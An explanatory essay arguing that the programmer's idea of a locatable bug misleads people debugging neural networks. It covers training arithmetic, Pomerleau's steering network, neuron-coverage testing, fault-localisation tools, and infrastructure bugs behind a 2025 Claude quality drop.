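# Why the software bug mental model misleads engineers debugging neural networks

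## What a bug is and how a neural network gets its behaviour

A software bug is a flaw in a program that makes it behave wrongly. Programmers learn early to find the flawed line, change it, and check that the problem is gone. This routine assumes that a failure comes from one faulty place that somebody can find, change and keep fixed. That assumption is the software bug mental model, and the practice that goes with it can be called locate-and-delete debugging.

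Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, also go wrong, and software engineers and machine-learning researchers have applied the idea of a bug to them too. But a network's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs do well on some measure, rather than from instructions someone wrote line by line. Some failures of AI systems are still caused by a faulty line of code or a bad data file. Others result from the training as a whole, and an engineer can spend weeks looking for a faulty part that doesn't exist. Telling the two apart requires a fairly exact idea of what a bug is in an ordinary program and how training produces behaviour.

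### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, "bug" can mean a flaw, the wrong value it produces or the trouble the user sees. Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish the three. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state, such as a wrong number in memory, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it and it produces an error. The error may spread from component to component, and it causes a failure if it reaches the service that users receive. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

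Other authors describe the chain differently. The textbook *Why Programs Fail*, in its chapter *How Failures Come to Be*, starts with a defect in the code, followed by an "infection" of the program's state and then a failure. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) uses "error" for the programmer's mistake, which comes at the start of the chain rather than in the middle.

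Calling something a failure requires some idea of what the system ought to do. Wolfram shows this in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* with Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape. One very small machine returns n + 1 for every input n up to 6, but returns 9 for 7. If the machine is supposed to compute n + 1, this is a bug, and it recurs at 15, 23 and every eighth number after that. But the machine follows its own table of rules perfectly, so it has no bug relative to that table. Wolfram surveys all possible machines of this size, so nobody need have written this one to add. The bug exists only relative to a specification, which is an advance statement of what the system must do on each input.

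Specifications can also be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, which its written specification may not capture, and they conclude that failures can be "subjective and disputable". A program can follow its specification exactly and still be unacceptable to its users. The fault is then in the specification, and people may recognise the failure only by its consequences.

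### One bug, from complaint to regression test

Take a shop where an order of ten items or more costs 5 percent less. A programmer turns the rule into two lines:

```
if items > 10:
    total = total * 0.95
```

A customer orders ten notebooks at £4 each, pays £40 and complains. The programmer first reproduces the failure by entering the same order in a test copy of the program. She gets £40, but the rule requires £38.

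Next she traces it. Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* describes this stage as a loop that programmers borrow from the natural sciences: guess at a cause, derive a prediction, run an experiment, then refine or replace the guess. Her first guess is that the program miscounts, perhaps by treating ten identical notebooks as a single item. In that case `items` should hold 1. She pauses the program just before the comparison and finds 10, so the guess is wrong. Her second guess is that the comparison is wrong. Ten is not greater than ten, so the program skips the second line. She changes `>` to `>=`, runs the order again and gets £38. For Zeller, this pair of runs establishes the cause, because the failure occurs with the old code but not with the new, and nothing else has changed.

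The successful run does not show that the program is correct. Zeller warns that other defects may remain, and that in larger programs a fix can introduce new problems. Avižienis and colleagues therefore have engineers repeat their checks after every correction, a step they call nonregression verification. Its common form is the regression test, a small stored check that runs against each later version of the program. Here it would check that ten notebooks cost £38. It would also check that nine cost £36 and eleven £41.80, prices that the old code already got right. If a colleague retypes the old comparison next year, the test fails before a customer pays too much.

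In the dependability vocabulary, the fault is the comparison, which is dormant unless an order contains exactly ten items. The error is a total in memory that lacks the discount. The failure is the charge of £40. If the customer had abandoned the order before paying, there would have been an error but no failure.

The programmer also knows which orders her fix will affect. For whole numbers, "greater than 10" and "at least 10" differ only at ten, so the fix changes the price only for ten-item orders. She can tell this by reading the line, without running the program.

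### How training sets the weights

A neural network also has code, but most of it describes arithmetic. The network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and repeats these steps. Together, the weights determine the output.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through about the smallest useful case, a classifier that estimates the probability that a film review is favourable. It reduces a review to six numbers. Their sample review has 3 positive words, 2 negative words, one yes-or-no mark for the presence of "no" (1), 3 first- and second-person pronouns, another mark for an exclamation mark (0), and a length of 66 words and punctuation marks, which enters as its logarithm, 4.19. Each number has a weight. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and adds one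 further adjustable number, the bias:

z = (2.5 × 3) + (−5.0 × 2) + (−1.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) + (2.0 × 0) + (0.7 × 4.19) + 0.1 = 0.833

The function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) then turns z into a probability of 0.70. This is above one half, so the verdict is "favourable".

Suppose the reviewer hated the film. The verdict is then wrong, but the arithmetic contains nothing like the mistyped comparison. Any change that lowers z by more than 0.833 reverses the verdict. Lowering the weight on positive words from 2.5 to 2.2 does this, as does lowering the weight on length from 0.7 to 0.5 or the bias from 0.1 to −0.8. Each of these changes also shifts the scores of other reviews, and changing the bias shifts all of them.

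In practice nobody picks such numbers by hand. Training starts from a collection of examples with known answers and a training objective, which is a quantity that the process raises or lowers. Jurafsky and Martin use the standard objective for this task, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. If the sample review is favourable, that probability is 0.70 and the loss is 0.36. If the review is unfavourable, the probability is 0.30 and the loss is 1.2. The aim is to find weights that minimise the average loss over all the examples.

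The method is gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. One gradient step moves every weight against its entry. For this classifier the rule is short:

change in a weight = learning rate × (correct answer − predicted probability) × input

The correct answer is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one. The learning rate is a small constant that sets the size of the step. For the bias, the input is always 1.

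Jurafsky and Martin work through one training step with a simplified classifier that counts only positive and negative words. All three adjustable numbers start at zero, so every review gets a probability of 0.5. The first training example, review A, is favourable and contains 3 positive words and 2 negative ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves the weight on positive words to 0.15, the weight on negative words to 0.10 and the bias to 0.05. Because the weight on negative words is now above zero, a word like "awful" counts in a film's favour for the moment. Jurafsky and Martin expect later unfavourable examples to bring that weight down. We can show this with a second step, using an unfavourable review B that contains 4 negative words and no positive ones.

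| | Start | After the step on A | After the step on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on positive words | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Weight on negative words | 0 | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Probability that A is favourable (it is) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Probability that B is favourable (it is not) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The step on A improves A's score but makes B's worse. The step on B corrects B and undoes most of A's improvement. The weight on positive words doesn't change in the second step only because B contains no positive words. Both steps are correct and the code has no fault; the steps conflict because the two reviews share weights. Over many examples, training settles on a compromise that keeps the average loss low. For a classifier this simple, the loss has a single minimum level, which training can reach from any starting point. Networks with several layers lack that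 guarantee, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so an engineer has no reference set of correct weights to compare with those of a trained network.

Such a network is roughly many of these classifiers arranged in layers, where each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. People chose the six numbers that describe a film review, but in a larger network training also determines the intermediate quantities, which need not correspond to anything with a name. A language model has the same form. It classifies the text so far by which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next.

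Karpathy's *microgpt* fits a complete language model of this kind into one short Python file. The course page *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026) gives its size as 4,192 weights and its training data as 32,033 first names. At each of 1,000 steps, the program takes one name, assigns a probability to each next letter, averages the losses and computes a gradient entry for every weight. A single loop then updates the weights one by one. The update includes a running average of earlier gradients, so even a weight that the current name does not involve can change. When training ends, the program prints twenty invented names. A mistake in the update loop would be an ordinary bug that a programmer could trace to a line of code. But no line describes what makes a name plausible, so a programmer who dislikes one of the twenty names has no line to correct.

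Developers train commercial language models the same way, but at a much larger scale. Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026), a guide to Karpathy's file, gives figures of hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of training tokens, and lists two further stages after the first long round of prediction. In fine-tuning, developers continue training from the weights produced by the first round, using the same gradient steps on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

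In reinforcement learning, the network trains on its own outputs instead of model answers. Each output receives a score, called the reward signal, which may come from human raters, an automatic check (such as whether code passes its tests) or a second network trained to predict the raters' judgements. Gradient steps then make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In the simplest versions, the score applies to the whole answer, so an update strengthens everything in a successful answer, including parts that didn't contribute to the score.

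Developers can also steer a model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that they place before the user's text. This requires no training and changes the network's input, not its weights.

### What the discount repair takes for granted

The repair of the discount rule succeeded because four things were true of the program:

1. There is a specification.
2. The failure has a location.
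3. Changing that location removes the failure for good.
4. Everything else stays as it was.

Large programs meet these conditions only in part, as engineers openly acknowledge in the literature. A fair comparison therefore sets a neural network against real software, including its elusive faults, rather than against two lines of discount code.

The shop's rule fixed the price of every possible order before the program existed. A training objective specifies much less. The cross-entropy loss is an average over the training examples, and it is lower when the network assigns higher probabilities to their known answers. Training can therefore leave some of those answers wrong if doing so lowers the average, and the loss does not specify the correct output for any other input. Morovati and colleagues accordingly caution that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a fault in the system,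 whereas in traditional software they treat a mismatch between expected and actual output as a sign of one.

Programmers learn to think of a bug as having a location. The chapter *Fixing the Defect* in *Why Programs Fail* tells the reader to look for "the actual location of the defect". In the discount example, that location is one comparison. Avižienis and colleagues are more guarded, writing that system failures often turn out on later examination to come from several coexisting faults. Most of the faults left in large and complex software are also elusive, meaning they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are very hard to reproduce.

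The fix in the discount program is permanent because the computer evaluates `>=` the same way on every run, and the regression test will fail if someone reintroduces the bug. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts ordinary software with the language models of 2025 on grounds close to these four. It says that a bug in ordinary code does not return once fixed, although a footnote jokes that this depends on somebody having written the tests. Another footnote concedes that the essay's generalisations about software break down for distributed systems and parallel code. The essay claims without qualification that developers who retrain a misbehaving language model know only that the behaviour no longer appears on the prompts they tried, and that some untried prompt may bring it back. It bases this claim on how such models work and doesn't measure how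 often the behaviour returns.

Even a conventional repair can disturb the rest of the program. Avižienis and colleagues list this among the imperfections of fault removal, since removing one fault may introduce another. The programmer in the shop could rule this out by reading a single line. In the two-review training run, the step that lowered review B to 0.36 also lowered review A from 0.67 to 0.54.

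## How debugging ideas were carried into machine learning

### A network that steered by the grass

Researchers were diagnosing failures in neural networks decades before today's chatbots. Around 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a small network to steer a vehicle. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes the network, which takes in a coarse camera image, passes it through four intermediate units and outputs a steering direction. Training adjusted its weights to match a human driver's steering over less than two miles of highway. The network then drove that highway for about four miles, until it swerved so sharply at a bridge that the safety driver had to take over.

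Pomerleau looked for the cause much as a programmer would, by varying the input and watching the output. He ran the network on 180 recorded road images and compared its steering with the human driver's. On the 32 images with a guardrail at the left edge of the road, the average error was more than twice that of the whole set. He then examined the weights and found that all four intermediate units had large weights on the upper corners of the image and gave little weight to the middle. Throughout the training stretch, grass had filled the upper left corner, and the network had learned to steer by the size of the grassy patch, which was a good guide to how far the vehicle had drifted. On the bridge, a concrete barrier stood where the grass had been. In *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, Pomerleau recalled the episode as his first struggle with the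 opacity of neural networks. The article credits the discovery to his extensive tests of the network's responses.

He had found the cause, but he couldn't fix it by removing one faulty unit because all four relied on the grass. He changed the training images instead. His first attempt, random speckle over the whole image, made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. He then added or removed whole objects, mostly near the upper corners, in three out of every four presentations of an image, so the grass was no longer a dependable guide. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the road's width disrupted its steering.

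### Neurons in place of lines of code

Pomerleau borrowed a programmer's way of investigating, and in the late 2010s researchers in software testing went further by matching the parts of a program to the parts of a network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) began with code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Programmers measure it because a test can't expose a bug in a line it never runs.

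Pei and colleagues draw a program and a network side by side. They compare the network's neurons (its individual units) to program statements, since each transforms the output of earlier ones. The program misbehaves for a single input value, which random tests would almost never hit. The network sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, tests on ordinary photographs are unlikely to show this. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a network has no explicit branches, and that a neuron's influence fades gradually as its output falls.

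Code coverage itself was no use to them. In most of the systems they tested, one random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than a tenth of the neurons. They therefore counted neurons:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test ÷ all neurons

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. With the activation threshold at 0, a test covers four of the six neurons, or 67 percent. With the threshold at 0.75, the same test on the same network covers only one, or 17 percent. Code coverage doesn't require choosing a threshold, because a line of code either runs or doesn't.

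DeepXplore also had to recognise wrong outputs without a specification. It runs several networks trained for the same task and treats a disagreement as a sign that at least one is probably wrong. It then applies gradient steps to the image, not the weights, to increase both the disagreement and the coverage. Pei and colleagues found thousands of wrong outputs in 15 networks this way. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a bend, but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Retraining on the generated images raised accuracy by up to 3 percent.

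DeepXplore found real failures, but it identifies the inputs that trigger them rather than a defective neuron. Pei and colleagues proposed repairing the networks through their training data. This distinction became less clear as the work reached the public. In March 2018, Scientific American's *When AI Steers Us Astray* described DeepXplore as a debugging tool that "can pinpoint errors that cause neural networks to make mistakes" and that tests each neuron individually.

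Other researchers extended the comparison. *TensorFuzz* (2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. In this technique, a tool repeatedly mutates inputs and keeps those that reach new behaviour. The paper cautions, however, that coverage methods for programs do not transfer straightforwardly to networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classed neuron coverage as the network version of statement coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still reasoned that because covering more of a program's statements exposes more problems, tests of a network should cover its neurons' activity.

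### The suspicious neuron

Coverage concerns how much the tests have reached. Programmers also have automatic methods for guessing where a known bug is. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the family called spectrum-based fault localisation: a tool records which statements run in passing and failing tests, ranks the statements by suspicion, and leaves the programmer to inspect them in order. One widely used score, Tarantula, is

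suspicion = F ÷ (F + P)

where F is the share of failing tests that run the statement and P is the share of passing tests that run it. Take the shop's discount program, with tests for nine, ten and eleven notebooks. Only the test for ten fails. Every test runs the comparison, so F and P are both 1 and its score is 0.5. The line that applies the discount runs only for eleven notebooks, so F is 0 and its score is 0. The comparison comes first in the ranking, and it is indeed the bug.

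*DeepFault* (2019) applies the same formula to neurons, with wrong outputs in place of failed tests and active neurons in place of executed statements. A neuron that is active on 80 percent of the misclassified images and 20 percent of the correctly classified ones scores 0.8. *DeepFault* treats the highest-scoring neurons as probably badly trained and in need of further adjustment.

The score is weaker evidence of a fault for a neuron than for a line of code in the shop example. Suppose a neuron responds to fog, and the network does badly on foggy photographs. The neuron will score high even if it detects fog perfectly. A programmer can read the top-ranked line and compare it with the pricing rule, but an engineer has no written rule to compare the neuron with.

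In *DeepFD*, Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022) reject the analogy between a faulty neuron and a faulty statement as a possible "detour". Like Morovati and colleagues, they hold that a wrong prediction does not necessarily mean there is a fault. They also object that knowing which neuron is faulty gives a developer little to act on. Adjusting its weights may even hide the real cause, such as an unsuitable training objective, which stays in the training program and affects the next network too. They therefore search the training program, where ordinary bugs occur.

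### Whether neuron coverage tracks defects

Doubts about neuron coverage appeared within two years of DeepXplore. Most of the tests involve adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found such examples throughout the space that the coverage measures divide up. It suggested that earlier successes came from deliberately searching for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage had contributed little. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the finding in its title.

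In a larger test, Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples to also activate more neurons, and produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Suites with higher coverage should have caught more errors if coverage were a good target, but only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with coverage and naturalness negatively correlated in 44 of 64 results.

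They warn only against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, and do not call it useless. They also cite evidence that code coverage may not track defects in ordinary programs either. The poor results for neuron coverage are therefore not enough to show that networks differ from programs, since code coverage may have been a weaker measure than its popularity suggested.

Researchers have tried to design better measures. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading one from 2023, which scores a test suite by how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If one neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger suite scores worse. This can't happen with code coverage, because a line that has been run still counts as covered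 when tests are added. The measure's designers avoided the problem by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.42 percent.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, applied seven coverage measures to five language models. Inputs that caused a model to make errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the extra coverage came from the inputs being new, whether or not they exposed an error. The measures were better at judging the variety of a test suite, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another.

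The evidence against using neuron coverage to detect defects is fairly strong for adversarial examples, but there is little evidence either way for other failures. Kim and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested coverage on ordinary mistakes and still lack a good collection of real faults.

An illustration in DeepXplore suggests one reason for neuron coverage's weak results. A photograph of a face activates the nose neuron, and a photograph of a red car activates the red neuron. Together they cover both neurons, but they don't test how the network handles a clown's red nose, which activates both at once. Code coverage also misses bugs that need two conditions at once, but the gap matters more in a network, where almost every output depends on many neurons together.

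### Two essays against the analogy

While testing researchers argued about measures, other writers asked whether people should think of AI as software at all. David Manheim's essay *AI Is Not Software* (2024) compares a model with a wedding photograph. Software stores and edits the photograph, but nobody fixes a bad picture by correcting the camera's source code. Similarly, software creates and runs a model, but the model itself is a set of numbers that nobody chose individually. When a model misbehaves, Manheim writes, developers train it further or change the prompt rather than altering the original training data.

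Boyd Kane's LessWrong essay, *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, lists beliefs that Kane considers true of ordinary software and false of modern AI.

| Belief about ordinary software | Kane's claim about AI |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in the code cause vulnerabilities | The usual cause is training data, through the combined effect of much of the dataset |
| Careful analysis of the code reveals the bug | Nobody can deduce which data caused a behaviour |
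| A fixed bug does not come back | An untested prompt may bring it back |
| The same code does the same thing every time | Tiny changes to the input can change the output drastically |
| Developers can build to a specification written beforehand | Developers can meet narrow, testable specifications but cannot guarantee general behaviour |

The claim about tracing behaviour to data is the most overstated. Pomerleau traced his network's swerve to a feature of its training images and removed the problem by changing them. Kane's argument rests on the size of datasets. One popular dataset has about 11.25 trillion words, which would take a person more than 85,000 years to read. That doesn't rule out automatic methods of tracing behaviour to data, which researchers have since developed with mixed success.

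Kane also understates the role of coding mistakes. Cao and colleagues cite several studies that traced poor results to faults in training programs. Kane's claim about repeated runs is about sensitivity to small changes in input, since he concedes that an identical prompt should in principle get an identical response. DeepXplore's darkened photograph supports that claim. Ordinary programs can also change their output abruptly, as the shop's program does where the discount begins, but unlike with a neural network, the programmer could find that point by reading the code.

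His doubts about fixes and specifications are better founded, but in each comparison he is too generous to conventional software, where fixes and specifications also go wrong.

### Ordinary software breaks the assumptions too

A commenter on Manheim's essay objected more generally that AI is still software, and that the beliefs in question were never true of all software. Another pointed out that systems engineers routinely build dependable machines from undependable parts. For example, they duplicate a vehicle's steering motors, or surround a model with code that takes over when the model's confidence drops. Manheim replied that these methods apply equally to factories, and that engineers who use them still have to learn the particular ways AI components fail. Kane concedes part of the objection in a footnote on distributed systems and parallel code, which make up much of the software that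 large companies run.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has long argued that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software probably mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The code met its requirements, so a programmer checking it against them would have found no bug.

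Richard Cook, a physician who studied safety in medicine and other hazardous work, questioned the idea that an accident has a single cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, he argues that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a disaster requires several small failures to coincide, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. He calls it "fundamentally wrong" to name one of them the root cause, and attributes the practice to a social need to blame something specific. Removing that one failure does little for future safety, he argues, because the mix of hidden flaws keeps changing and the same accident was unlikely to recur anyway. The web engineer John Allspaw endorses Cook's view in *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post on Kitchen Soap, and blames the search for single causes on the habit of explaining systems by their parts.

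These arguments show that locate-and-delete debugging is a simplification even for conventional systems, but those systems still differ from neural networks because an investigator can compare a part with what somebody meant it to do. Cook's small failures are separate, such as a broken backup or a skipped check, and investigators can often name them. Because each was necessary, removing any one would have prevented that particular accident. Leveson's flawed requirement is something a person wrote and can rewrite.

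Nobody had assigned a purpose to any particular weight in Pomerleau's network, and the weights suited the road it had trained on. The training data was arguably at fault, since it contained too few bridges, though Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have helped. Bridges are rare, so the network could still have achieved a lower total error by following the grass almost everywhere and steering badly on the few bridges it met.

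## Failures in machine learning that are ordinary bugs

Many failures of machine-learning systems are ordinary bugs, unlike the swerving of Pomerleau's network, which happened without any mistake in the code. Somebody wrote a wrong line, loaded a file in the wrong format or sent requests to the wrong machine, and correcting the mistake stops the failure. Locate-and-delete debugging suits these cases, and an engineer who starts by blaming the training data will lose time.

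### Outages in one of Google's training pipelines

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest training pipelines, a chain of programs that continually processes data and trains models on it. They drew on almost 15 years of running such systems. They classified each outage by whether it was related to machine learning and whether it was related to the pipeline being distributed, meaning spread over many cooperating computers. Most outages were not specific to machine learning, and more were related to the distributed design than to machine learning. McGlohon, another Google engineer, reports in *Demystifying ML in Production* that 30 percent were "inherent to ML" and 40 percent "inherent to distributed systems". The usual causes she lists are new versions that engineers hadn't checked properly before release, overloaded servers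 and unexpected interactions between systems.

Underwood (2021) made the same point to reliability engineers with a fable about a yarn shop. The shop's recommendation model starts making odd suggestions, and revenue falls. The cause is a supply-chain problem. The model can't recommend yarn the shop doesn't have, so retraining it would not help.

The study covers only outages in one pipeline at one company. A pipeline that delivers its model on time hasn't had an obvious outage, even if the model has learned something its developers dislike, so the 30 percent probably understates how often learned behaviour is the problem. The study better supports the narrower claim that when a service worked yesterday and fails today, an engineer should suspect the ordinary machinery first.

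### Faults in the code that trains a network

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, studied the mistakes developers make when they build neural networks. They started with bug reports and code changes from GitHub projects that use the main deep-learning libraries. They discarded 97 of a random sample of 100, mostly because these dealt with generic programming bugs, which suggests that most of the repair work was ordinary debugging even in projects built around neural networks.

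They then filtered for machine-learning vocabulary, read 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 developers and researchers. They found 375 faults specific to deep learning and sorted them into 92 types under five headings: the model's structure, the shape and format of its data, training, graphics processor use, and calls to the software library. They also surveyed 21 other developers about 15 categories of fault. For 13 of those categories, at least half of the developers had encountered such a fault.

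The most common fault on GitHub and Stack Overflow was an array with the wrong dimensions, which a programmer can find and correct. Interviewees more often mentioned a lack of data preprocessing, an unsuitable network structure or too little training data. A shortage of training data can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, so the taxonomy includes more than ordinary bugs.

Researchers have also built tools that search for such faults automatically. According to *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), DeepLocalize records the values that pass between a network's layers during training, compares them with those from healthy training, and identifies the layer or setting responsible. DeepFD, by Cao and colleagues, instead identifies the type of fault, such as too few rounds of training. *DeepDiagnosis* (2021) and *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning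 Faults* (2023) compare tools and give separate figures for detecting that a model is faulty and for locating the fault.

| Comparison | Faulty models tested | Tool | Flagged as faulty | Fault located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepDiagnosis* | 53 | DeepLocalize | 45 | 26 |
| *DeepDiagnosis* | 53 | UMLAUT | 26 | 3 |
| *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* | 44 | DeepDiagnosis | 39 | 26 |
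| *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* | 44 | UMLAUT | 43 | 13 |

Every model in these tests was faulty, so a tool that always reported a fault would flag all of them. This may explain some of the 43 that UMLAUT flagged, because Morovati and colleagues found that it reported a problem with the activation function (the fixed function a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs) in every script they tested.

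Cao and colleagues explain that locating a fault is harder because a numerical anomaly, such as a value that is no longer a valid number, rarely appears where the fault is. DeepLocalize reports where the anomaly appears, but a learning rate that is too high, for instance, can cause an overflow in a correctly written layer. In their own test on 52 faulty programs, Cao and colleagues' tool, DeepFD, diagnosed 52 percent of the faults, compared with 27 percent for the best earlier tool.

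*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) also put DeepFD first on average. It put DeepDiagnosis last, though that tool had done well in its developers' own tests, so the rankings depend heavily on the choice of faulty programs. The newest comparison, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), adds the language model GPT-4 to four specialised tools and checks their answers against a list of known faults. One is a "sub-optimal" activation function in a network's third layer. The network runs as written, and the function counts as a fault because another choice would work better, which is a looser sense of "fault" than the shop's mistyped comparison.

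### Why these bugs stay silent

One developer told Humbatova and colleagues about a program that loaded image data with the dimensions in the wrong order. "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did", the developer said. Scrambled input often makes an ordinary program crash or print obvious nonsense, but a network in training adjusts its weights to whatever numbers it receives.

Suppose the code that prepares reviews for the film-review classifier counts every positive word twice, so the sample review enters with 6 positive words instead of 3. Training then settles on a weight of 1.25 instead of 2.5. The count times the weight is 7.5 either way, so the review still gets a probability of 0.70, and no test of accuracy will reveal the bug.

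Now suppose another programmer writes the counting code for the public website and gets it right. The model multiplies its weight of 1.25 by a count of 3, so z drops from 0.833 to −2.917 and the probability from 0.70 to 0.05. The failure appears on the website even though its counting code is correct. Correcting the original code without retraining the model would cause the same failure.

Training can't fully compensate for a bug that destroys information. If the code never recorded exclamation marks, adjustments to the other weights would partly make up for the missing feature, and accuracy would fall a little. But nobody knows in advance what accuracy the classifier should reach, so a slightly low score looks like the result of a hard task. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* likewise notes that a model with a bug often looks from the outside like one that is learning slowly.

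Trained models can also keep working despite damage. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that simulated hardware errors by corrupting calculations or stored values at random places in language models while they answered questions. Accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 percent on tasks where the models wrote out an answer. A drop of that size matters to users but doesn't trigger an alert by itself.

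### Three faults in the service that ran Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Developers posted broken code and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, and some suspected Anthropic of throttling the model or quietly replacing it. Anthropic denied this and on September 17 published a postmortem that traced the decline to three separate faults in its infrastructure.

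The first fault, which involved the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fault from August 5 to September 4 and records that it worsened from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

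The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It disrupted token generation, so some answers contained odd characters or broken code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third was in XLA, the compiler that translates a model's arithmetic into instructions for those chips. The program that runs a language model can limit the choice of each next token to the few most probable ones. XLA had a fast approximate method for finding those tokens, but a latent bug in the compiler made the method give wrong results, so the system chose poorer continuations more often than it should have. The bug affected Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, for almost two weeks.

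The symptoms were inconsistent because the faults overlapped. Between August 25 and September 2, a Sonnet 4 user could encounter the routing fault, the corrupted output or neither. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so the answer to a question could depend on which machine received it. Anthropic's account of the problem changed as it investigated. On September 9 its log listed two bugs. By September 12 it had found the causes and mitigated each one, and the final report described three bugs.

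Anthropic's evaluations had missed all this. One reason it gave was that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). Chance variation in test scores may be another reason. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of a 1,000-question test right, and a fault ruins 1 percent of its answers. The expected score falls to 79.2 percent, but chance alone can move such a score by about 2.5 points either way. A fault that ruined 16 percent of answers would show up clearly, but only if the test questions went through the affected servers.

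Privacy rules slowed the investigation too, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic isolate the bugs. Its engineers had a short program that reproduced the wrong output from the compiler fault. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected that this program only printed results, whereas a proper unit test would check them on every new version. He also noted that Anthropic's remedies relied on more evaluations. His criticism seems fair, because a direct test of the selection step could have caught that fault without measuring the quality of any answer.

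Such a test is possible because the software that runs a model has a specification, even though the model's behaviour doesn't. The weights and the arithmetic define what the output probabilities should be, and Anthropic has "strict equivalence standards" for its different platforms. In *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* (2025), Roune, a former software lead for one generation of TPUs, uses this basis to distinguish "buggy AI" from "wrong AI". Buggy AI would have given a better answer if the underlying software had worked, while wrong AI runs as intended but still can't work out the right thing to do.

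Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, when users complained about the quality of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, only one of which was a plain coding mistake. The tool was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

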